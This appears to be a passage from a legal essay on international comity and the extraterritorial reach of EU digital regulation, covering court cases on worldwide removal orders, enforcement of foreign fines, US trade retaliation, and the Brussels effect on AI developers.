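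The decision does not bind EU courts, and it may be overturned in Britain. Clearview received permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). An EU court would probably reach the same result on the argument about foreign states. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to a transfer of data from Facebook's Irish company to its American parent, even though US security agencies might then process the data. The cases differ, though, because Facebook was moving the data for its own business, while Clearview builds its database for government clients.

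### Narrowing an order

Comity has had more influence in disputes about orders to remove content. In these cases, the firm accepts that the law applies to it and contests only the order's geographic scope.

In 2015 the French privacy regulator, CNIL, told Google that when it removed links from searches for a person's name, it had to do so on every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them from its European versions and blocked them for searches made in France. CNIL fined Google €100,000, according to *Google v. CNIL*, a case note in the journal European Papers. France's highest administrative court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

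Google won on the main point in September 2019, when the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that EU law does not require a search engine to remove links from all its versions worldwide, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019). A search engine that must remove links has to do so on its versions for all member states and discourage users there from finding them on other versions. The Court observed that many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, and that the balance between privacy and access to information is likely to vary around the world. It thought the EU legislature could impose a worldwide duty but saw no sign that it had. The Court took other countries' differing choices as a reason not to assume a global rule, which is close to prescriptive comity, although the judgment does not use the word "comity".

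However, paragraph 72 leaves national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the competing rights under their own standards. European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) argued that this paragraph appears to neutralise Google's victory. The French court nonetheless annulled the fine in 2020 because no French statute gave CNIL the power to order removal outside the EU.

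Nine days after the Google judgment, the CJEU decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (*Judgment in Case C-18/18*, 2019). An Austrian Green politician wanted Facebook to take down a post insulting her, along with identical and equivalent ones. The Court held that the E-Commerce Directive did not prevent a national court from ordering their removal worldwide "within the framework of the relevant international law". It left it to member states to take that law into account, but did not say which rules of international law would limit such an order.

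The two judgments are more consistent than they appear. In both, the Court found that the EU legislature had neither required nor forbidden orders with worldwide effect. Any restraint on such orders therefore depends on national law and judges.

The DSA gives those judges more guidance. Under recital 36, an order to act against illegal content should in principle take effect only in the member state that issues it. It may go further if the content is illegal under EU law itself, or if the authority considers that the rights at stake require a wider scope. In the second case, the authority must respect international law and consider the interests of comity. The recital's grammar suggests that comity does not apply to the first case, which is harmless if the order reaches only the rest of the EU but not if it applies worldwide. Article 9, which is binding, refers to general principles of international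 law where relevant but does not mention comity.

Neither provision specifies how much weight comity should have, and courts elsewhere have weighed it differently. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. A Canadian court ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority called Google's comity argument theoretical and said Google could ask the lower court to change the order if obeying it would mean breaking another country's law.

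Google then sued in California, where a federal judge held that American law shielded it from such an order and blocked enforcement in the United States. Google took that ruling back to British Columbia in 2018 and lost again. The Canadian judge pointed out that American law did not forbid Google to remove the sites, even though it did not require Google to do so. This is the true-conflict test from *Hartford Fire*, and under it the American ruling gave the court no reason to narrow the Canadian order.

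An Australian judge took another approach in May 2024. After a man stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X blocked them in Australia, but Australians could still see them through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The Commissioner asked the Federal Court to keep in force a temporary order hiding the posts from everyone. The statute required "all reasonable steps", and Justice Geoffrey Kennett did not think worldwide removal was reasonable. He thought it clearly conflicted with the comity of nations because it would let an Australian regulator decide what people in every other country could see. He also doubted that an American court would enforce such an order.

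No American law obliged X to show the video, so X would have lost under the Canadian test. Kennett gave weight to other countries' authority over what their own people may see, even if they had made no contrary rule. The facts of the cases also differ, since most legal systems prohibit the theft of trade secrets, while many people would regard footage of an attack as news. Kennett's ruling was provisional, and the Commissioner dropped the case the next month. Recital 36 is closer to his approach than to the Canadian one, since it refers to the *interests* of comity and does not require a conflict of laws. A French or German judge who followed it would have good reason not to extend an order abroad in a dispute over political speech, and less reason in one over stolen designs.

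### Helping another state enforce

American comity doctrine, including *Hartford Fire* and *Empagran*, governs how American judges apply American statutes and does not bind the EU or its courts. In an American court, the same doctrine can favour the EU. In 2017, after the United States demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, the European Commission filed a brief with the Supreme Court. The Commission urged that any state's law with cross-border effects, including the EU's own, be applied with international comity in mind. An American company might reasonably cite that brief to the Commission when objecting to EU rules.

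American courts will not normally enforce an EU fine. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that no country's courts execute the penal laws of another. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court defined a penal law as one whose purpose is to punish an offence against the public rather than to give a private person a remedy. Most American states have also adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and other penalties. Fines under the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA go to public authorities and punish breaches of public duties, so they almost certainly fall under the rule against enforcing foreign penalties.

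American courts may be more willing to enforce an award to a private person than a regulator's fine. A French court ordered Alan Wofsy, an art publisher in San Francisco, to pay €2 million for reproducing photographs of Picasso's works. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that this was not a penalty, although the French court had set a fixed sum for each infringement to deter further ones. In 2022 it rejected his argument that enforcement would violate American policy on fair use, because his copying was not fair use. By the same logic, compensation awarded to a person for a GDPR breach could be enforceable in the United States even if the regulator's fine for the same breach was not.

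The SPEECH Act of 2010 also forbids American courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. Congress passed it to stop people from suing American writers in London, where libel law favoured claimants. The Act covers only defamation and similar claims, so it would not cover a typical DSA fine. To refuse enforcement of other judgments that restrict speech, American courts rely on a general exception for judgments that offend public policy.

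A British case has tested this defence. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer requests for information, and added daily penalties. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks to keep children from pornography. The companies behind 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, claiming that its demands violated their constitutional rights. Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* reports that Ofcom asked the court, among other things, to defer to the British proceedings as a matter of comity.

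Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' suit in September 2026 because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign state, was immune. The forums argued that the exception for commercial activity applied, but he found that Ofcom's conduct was regulatory. He wrote that the forums wanted to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether the First Amendment protected them.

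Dodge classifies sovereign immunity as a form of comity, so here comity protected the foreign regulator from the American companies. The Commission could probably claim the same protection, since a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the European Community, the EU's predecessor, qualified as an agency of a foreign state under the immunity statute.

But immunity does not help a regulator collect fines. Contreras added that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal ones. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats his remarks as settling the matter, though they do not bind later courts. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and his title overstates what happened. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom would at some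 point be unable to recover the money. She accurately described the limits of jurisdiction to enforce, but conceded nothing about whether the UK may make the rule. Enforcement has still been weak in practice. Firms had paid only two of the eleven fines imposed under the British act since March 2025, and three of the sites had changed nothing, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

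The firms with the strongest objection to the EU's reach, those with no business in Europe, are also the hardest for the EU to collect fines from. 4chan says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. Clearview is in much the same position. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total, and the Austrian privacy group noyb said in 2025 that Clearview had ignored the fines. Google, Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, have subsidiaries and customers in the EU, where national courts must enforce a Commission fine under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, so the EU can collect from them without an American court.

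### Evidence and the GDPR

American courts also weigh EU law when a party to a lawsuit resists handing over documents held in Europe. The leading case is *Aérospatiale* (1987), which arose when people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sued two French manufacturers. The companies said the plaintiffs had to request evidence through an international convention, and that a French statute made it a crime to supply it in any other way. The Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that a foreign ban does not deprive an American court of the power to order disclosure. A judge should instead consider:

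- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far refusing would harm American interests, and how far complying would harm those of the other state.

In 2020 a federal court in New Jersey applied these factors to the GDPR. Car owners had accused Mercedes-Benz of misleading them about diesel emissions, and the company wanted to black out employees' names in documents from Germany. The court refused. It gave more weight to the American interest in protecting consumers than to the EU's interest in privacy, partly because an existing order let the company mark foreign personal data as highly confidential.

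The conflict in such cases is often weaker than companies suggest. Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, but it leaves other grounds for transfer intact, including Article 49's provision for transfers necessary for legal claims. A European company can often satisfy both the foreign court and EU law by disclosing less and protecting what it does disclose. In response to comity objections, courts tend to issue confidentiality orders and narrow the requests, and only occasionally refuse to order disclosure.

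### Routes to the Court of Justice

EU courts have no doctrine of comity that a company can plead against an EU statute. The company would have to argue that the statute breaks customary international law or is disproportionate, or that the court should interpret it narrowly to avoid either result. The first argument is hard to win because the Court of Justice said in the airlines' case that it would ask only whether the EU institutions had made a manifest error in applying customary law.

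A private company can no longer challenge the AI Act directly, because the deadline of about two months expired in 2024. If a national authority takes action against it, the company can still challenge the Act indirectly by contesting that decision in a national court. The court may refer questions to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, and it must do so if it thinks an EU statute is invalid, because only the EU's courts can declare one invalid.

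The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a model provider would normally ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The provider can raise a plea of illegality, arguing that the article on which the decision rests is unlawful. If the plea succeeds, the court annuls the decision, but the article remains in force. The provider has to wait for a measure with binding legal effects, because the court will not review a preliminary step.

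Amazon challenged its designation as a very large online platform under the DSA, arguing that the underlying article violated its fundamental rights, and the General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. Zalando, a German retailer, had lost a similar challenge that September, while Meta and TikTok won a dispute over how the Commission calculates its supervisory fee. None of these judgments depended on the DSA's territorial reach. X appealed in February 2026 against a fine of €120 million, but in its public statement it complained mainly about the investigation, its rights of defence and the Commission's interpretation of X's duties.

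No EU court has yet ruled on the AI Act's reach abroad. The Commission's first fine against a model provider could lead to a case on the question, but a provider that sells in Europe would have a weak comity objection. A better test would be a foreign company covered only because its system's output is used in the EU. Its case would probably reach the Court of Justice by preliminary reference, and only if a national authority thought it worth pursuing a company that might never pay a fine.

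## Comity in the trade dispute and the Brussels effect

American critics of EU digital law also use comity as a political argument outside the courts. In *Why Trump's Tech Defense in the EU Is an 'America First' Policy* (2026), Joel Thayer, head of the Digital Progress Institute, a policy group, uses it to justify trade action. He defines comity as the mutual respect sovereign nations show each other when enforcing their laws. He argues that the EU eroded it through the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that limits how the largest platforms treat competitors and business customers. He says that responding with US tariffs would be reciprocity, not protectionism.

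Thayer calls comity a fundamental principle of international law. This overstates its force, because a state that withholds comity breaks no legal duty. Reciprocity is part of the doctrine, as *Hilton* shows, but in that case the Supreme Court withheld from France only what French courts withheld from Americans. A tariff on Italian cheese in response to a fine on Google is retaliation in an unrelated field, and the case law on comity does not support it.

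His evidence that the United States practises comity is also mixed. He cites the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets governments that have an agreement with Washington request data directly from American companies. But it also obliges those companies to give American investigators data stored anywhere in the world, which effectively settled the dispute over Microsoft's Irish emails in Washington's favour.

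### The argument about American speech

The House Judiciary Committee has focused on speech. In July 2025 its Republican staff argued in a report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, that the DSA works as a worldwide speech code because platforms generally keep one set of rules for all users. The staff described a Commission workshop with platforms where an exercise treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. They also cited a French police request that X remove an American account's satirical post about French immigration policy.

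Lorcán Price, a lawyer at the conservative Christian group ADF International, developed the argument before the committee in February 2026. In *Can't Run; Can't Hide*, Price (2026) argued that a platform with uniform global policies may remove posts that are legal in America because it risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. He called compliance under that threat "not truly voluntary".

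Price is less reliable on the law. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to give users a way to report content they think is illegal, but he told the committee that it prohibits illegal content, so that whatever is illegal in one member state becomes illegal everywhere. Removal orders should in principle apply only in the state that issues them. He also presented the €120 million fine on X as punishment for free speech, although by his own account the Commission fined X for misleading verification badges, an inadequate register of advertisements and blocking researchers' access to data.

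Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the committee's chairman in 2025 that the DSA applies to services offered in the EU, not in the United States. Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, has also said that the DSA does not require platforms to impose European speech rules on Americans. Both are right about what the law requires, but neither reply refutes Price's point about incentives. Keller warned in 2024 that laws such as the DSA push platforms to run content moderation like a bank's compliance department, with standardised procedures that auditors can check. Standardising its procedures gives a company less reason to keep a separate set for Americans.

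The critics' best example is a letter in which an EU official went further than the law did. In August 2024, Elon Musk was about to interview Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on X. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner then responsible for the DSA, published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under the act and warning of spillovers into the EU. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter with its president, and no order followed. Still, a senior EU official's use of EU law to warn about an American political interview during an American election is hard to reconcile with comity, even though people in Europe could watch it.

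### Reach, discrimination and cost

Critics often combine this complaint about reach with complaints about discrimination and cost, although a rule can have any one of these faults without the others.

Thayer's main evidence of discrimination is that the DMA initially covered seven companies, six of them American. His count includes Booking.com, which the Commission added in 2024 to the six companies it had designated in 2023. Booking.com has an American parent, but its head office is in Amsterdam. Thayer also points to a 2021 proposal by Andreas Schwab, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the DMA, to raise the size thresholds. Analysts at a Washington think tank thought this would have spared European companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that the Commission has consistently rejected the charge of discrimination.

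If the EU chose the DMA's thresholds to single out American companies, that would be a serious matter under trade law. It would be equally serious if the DMA applied only to sales in Paris, so this objection does not depend on the law's extraterritorial reach. The AI Act has the opposite problem, because its duties for general-purpose models apply to the French developer Mistral as they do to OpenAI, but its output rule can cover a company from any country with only a very slight connection to the EU.

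Price cites a technology industry association's estimate that EU digital rules cost a large American company about $430 million a year, with the DSA alone costing about $150 million. The association represents companies that pay these costs and want the rules relaxed. Even if the figures are right, cost matters to comity mainly in relation to how closely a company is linked to the EU. High costs are easier to justify for a company that earns billions from Europeans than for one whose output reached Europe by chance.

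### Section 301

The trade law that Thayer invokes, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, covers all three complaints if the practices at issue harm American business. It allows the US Trade Representative (USTR), the official in charge of trade policy, to act against foreign practices that are discriminatory or unreasonable and that burden American commerce. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the procedure. USTR must give notice, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone requests one. It can then impose tariffs, subject to review every four years. The administration has relied on Section 301 more heavily since the Supreme Court struck down many of its other tariffs in 2026.

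This test is very different from comity. An EU rule might justify tariffs even if it applied only inside the EU and conflicted with no American law, while a rule that reached too far might not justify them if it cost American companies little. A court applying section 403 would weigh the EU's interest in regulating, but USTR, which is part of the complaining government, does not have to.

In December 2025, USTR threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral among others. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported that USTR was preparing a Section 301 investigation. Thayer wrote two months later as though one already existed. But as of May 2026, USTR's own list, *Section 301 Investigations*, contained no case on the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act.

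The dispute escalated in July. On 21 July, Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress had asked the president to act, including by opening trade investigations. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million. It found that Google's search rankings and its limits on how app developers could direct customers to offers elsewhere breached the DMA, according to Campbell (2026) in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*. On 24 July, Trump announced on social media that an investigation would begin immediately and predicted "a substantial TARIFF". He also said that the penalties "will be entirely reversed", according to Superville and Binkley (2026) in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*.

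A post by the president does not by itself start a Section 301 case. When USTR (2026) opened its investigations into goods made with forced labour, it published a notice giving the start date, comment deadline and hearing date. In August, Covington still described the investigation into EU technology fines as one that USTR *may* open, and it is unclear whether USTR has done so since. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) explains that the tariffs the United States proposed in November on the EU and 13 other economies came from a separate investigation into excess factory capacity.

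The July announcement did not extend to the AI Act. Trump complained about fines, and the Commission had not fined anyone under that act. The lawmakers' letter concerned the DMA and the DSA. USTR could define a formal investigation more broadly.

### Forbidding companies to comply

Tariffs put pressure on the EU but leave companies free to obey EU law. To create a true conflict, a state has to forbid companies from complying, which Congress authorised in the dispute over airline emissions.

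The EU has had a law of this kind since 1996. It adopted Council Regulation 2271/96, known as the blocking statute, in response to American sanctions that penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation lists the American laws concerned and declares that their extraterritorial application violates international law. Article 5 forbids EU companies to comply with them, though the Commission may exempt a company that would otherwise suffer serious harm. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and companies can sue to recover losses those laws cause them. The EU updated the list in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions.

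*Bank Melli Iran* (C-124/20, 2021) shows how awkward this makes a company's position. Telekom Deutschland, a German company with substantial American business, had cancelled an Iranian bank's telephone and internet contracts without giving a reason. The Court of Justice held that it could do so in principle. But if the evidence suggested that the company was obeying American sanctions, the company had to prove that it had another reason. The Court also required the national judge to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses.

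The blocking statute did not keep European business in Iran. Total, the French oil company, gave up a large gas project there in 2018 because it could not risk losing access to American finance. A blocking law changes the legal position of a company facing conflicting demands from two states, but the company will still tend to obey whichever state can do it more harm.

In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He warned them that they might break American consumer law if they censored Americans or weakened the security of their data to satisfy foreign laws such as the DSA. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising users strong encryption and then secretly weakening it.

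Ferguson's letter is a warning about how he would interpret an existing statute, and it concerns what companies do to Americans. It does not create a true conflict with the DSA, because a platform can satisfy both authorities by applying European rules in Europe and other rules in the United States. The letter does make it riskier to apply EU rules worldwide.

Some American bills go further. The PROTECT USA Act, which Senator Bill Hagerty introduced in March 2025 and aimed at an EU directive, would forbid certain American companies to comply with foreign laws on supply-chain sustainability. A similar law on AI would create a true conflict. The GRANITE Act, a bill in Wyoming, would instead let Americans sue foreign governments that try to censor them. It would leave companies free to comply with foreign law, and a state legislature cannot remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, because that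 immunity comes from federal law.

A federal ban on complying with the AI Act would still give a company only a limited defence in Europe. The company could cite *Gencor*, where the court thought it relevant that South African law had not required the merger. The EU could answer that, under *Aérospatiale*, American courts do not let a foreign ban settle the matter either. In many cases the company could avoid the conflict by leaving the EU market, but American legislators are unlikely to want that outcome.

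### The charge of double standards

The blocking statute raises a question about the EU's consistency, since the EU condemned American law for reaching European companies abroad and now applies its own laws to American ones. The two cases differ in how closely the regulated activity is linked to the regulator's territory. Under the American sanctions, a French company could be penalized for investing in Iran even if it used no American staff, goods or dollars. Most of the AI Act applies to products sold in the EU or services used there. A regulator has a better claim to set conditions for what enters its market than to use access to that market to control unrelated business elsewhere.

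The difference is smaller in other cases. The United States also presents its sanctions as a condition of access to American banks and customers, and the EU similarly used access to its airports in its emissions scheme. On its widest reading, the output rule depends on a link that the company did not seek and could not control.

In the dispute over computer chips, the EU is currently the one objecting to another government's reach. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported on an American bill whose restrictions on trade with China could hit ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, objected that the EU's own export controls were effective. This is an argument from prescriptive comity, because it implies that the United States should respect how another government has chosen to regulate its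 own companies. Thayer makes the same demand of Brussels. Each side tends to notice only the other's reach, but some extensions of a law can still be more intrusive than others.

### Following EU rules by choice

Much of what Americans object to happens where EU law does not apply. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through markets. In the de facto version, companies follow EU rules worldwide because it suits them. In the de jure version, other governments copy the rules, often because companies that already follow them want their competitors to do the same.

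Bradford identified five conditions for the de facto effect:

- the market is large enough that companies will not give it up;
- the regulator has the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules;
- its rules are strict, so that a company meeting them usually satisfies other countries as well;
- the rules protect people who will not move, such as consumers, so that a company cannot escape by relocating;
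- the company cannot easily separate its European business from the rest, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

Comity does not straightforwardly apply to this process. It concerns what one state does in relation to another, and a company that adopts a European privacy policy in Texas exercises its own freedom under Texan law. The GDPR shows that this freedom can be real, because two large American companies facing the same law and the same scale of fines made opposite choices. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to customers worldwide. The same spring, Facebook moved some 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept them outside the GDPR.

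Price would answer that a company facing a fine of 6% of worldwide revenue has little choice. Such a fine gives the company a strong reason to obey in Europe, where compliance is mandatory. Although the fine is calculated on worldwide revenue, it does not punish the company for having other rules in America. The threat of a fine affects the company's conduct abroad only if the company cannot separate the two markets or fears that a mistake in separating them will be expensive, and large fines make that fear more reasonable.

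The comity objection is stronger when the EU deliberately exploits the difficulty companies have in complying only within the EU. A regulator that privately presses a platform to change its worldwide terms is seeking an effect it might not be entitled to order. So is a legislature that imposes a duty on a stage of production that happens only once, in another country.

The de jure effect is even harder to criticise on grounds of comity. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, treats copies of the DMA in other countries as an additional harm to American companies. These copies may well be costly, but a parliament in Seoul or Brasília that borrows a European law is exercising its own authority, and comity would require the United States to respect that choice.

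### Can a company build a separate AI for Europe?

Only the last of Bradford's conditions is in doubt for AI. Whether it holds depends on the stage at which a company must separate the European version of a product from the others. A chatbot's developer can change instructions, filters, labels and features by country fairly cheaply. It can also withhold a product from a country. Meta's licences for the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although Meta offered these models elsewhere. Duties that a company can meet when adapting a product for a country, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, need not spread beyond the EU.

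Testing and documentation requirements work differently. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office learns about the same model that Americans use, and it would be odd to fix a flaw only for Europeans. But the testing restricts nothing in America except to the extent that the company decides to change the model.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, applied Bradford's conditions to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They expected a de facto effect for at least some high-risk systems, especially those of large American technology companies. They based this forecast on economic reasoning and comparisons with earlier EU laws, and nobody can check it properly until the high-risk duties apply. They also wrote before lawmakers had settled the duties for general-purpose models.

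In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu were more sceptical about what would spread. They argued from the text of the AI Act that it is largely a product-safety law, poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. Countries that copied it might therefore import its procedures without much of the protection the EU says it wants to promote. They analysed the law and did not measure what companies do.

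Evidence about companies' behaviour is easy to misread. A company that mentions the AI Act in its annual report may only be listing a risk to its profits, so this does not show that the company complies in Europe, let alone worldwide. Practices that companies share may also have causes other than EU law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published frameworks for managing severe risks before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, and California has since required large developers to publish such frameworks. To attribute a worldwide practice to EU law, a researcher would need to show that the company changed it because of that law and could have limited the change to Europe.

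Training data is especially hard to separate by market. Developers train a large model at great expense and then adapt it for many markets, and they cannot reliably remove one book's influence afterwards. If a developer must respect European copyright opt-outs wherever it trains, it has to train a second model without those works, leave them out for everyone, or keep the model off the EU market. Most would probably leave them out for everyone. A French publisher's opt-out would then affect a model used in Ohio, where fair use might have allowed the copying. The reply that the Brussels effect is merely a market choice is weakest here, because the developer would have made the decision with few alternatives under recital 106.
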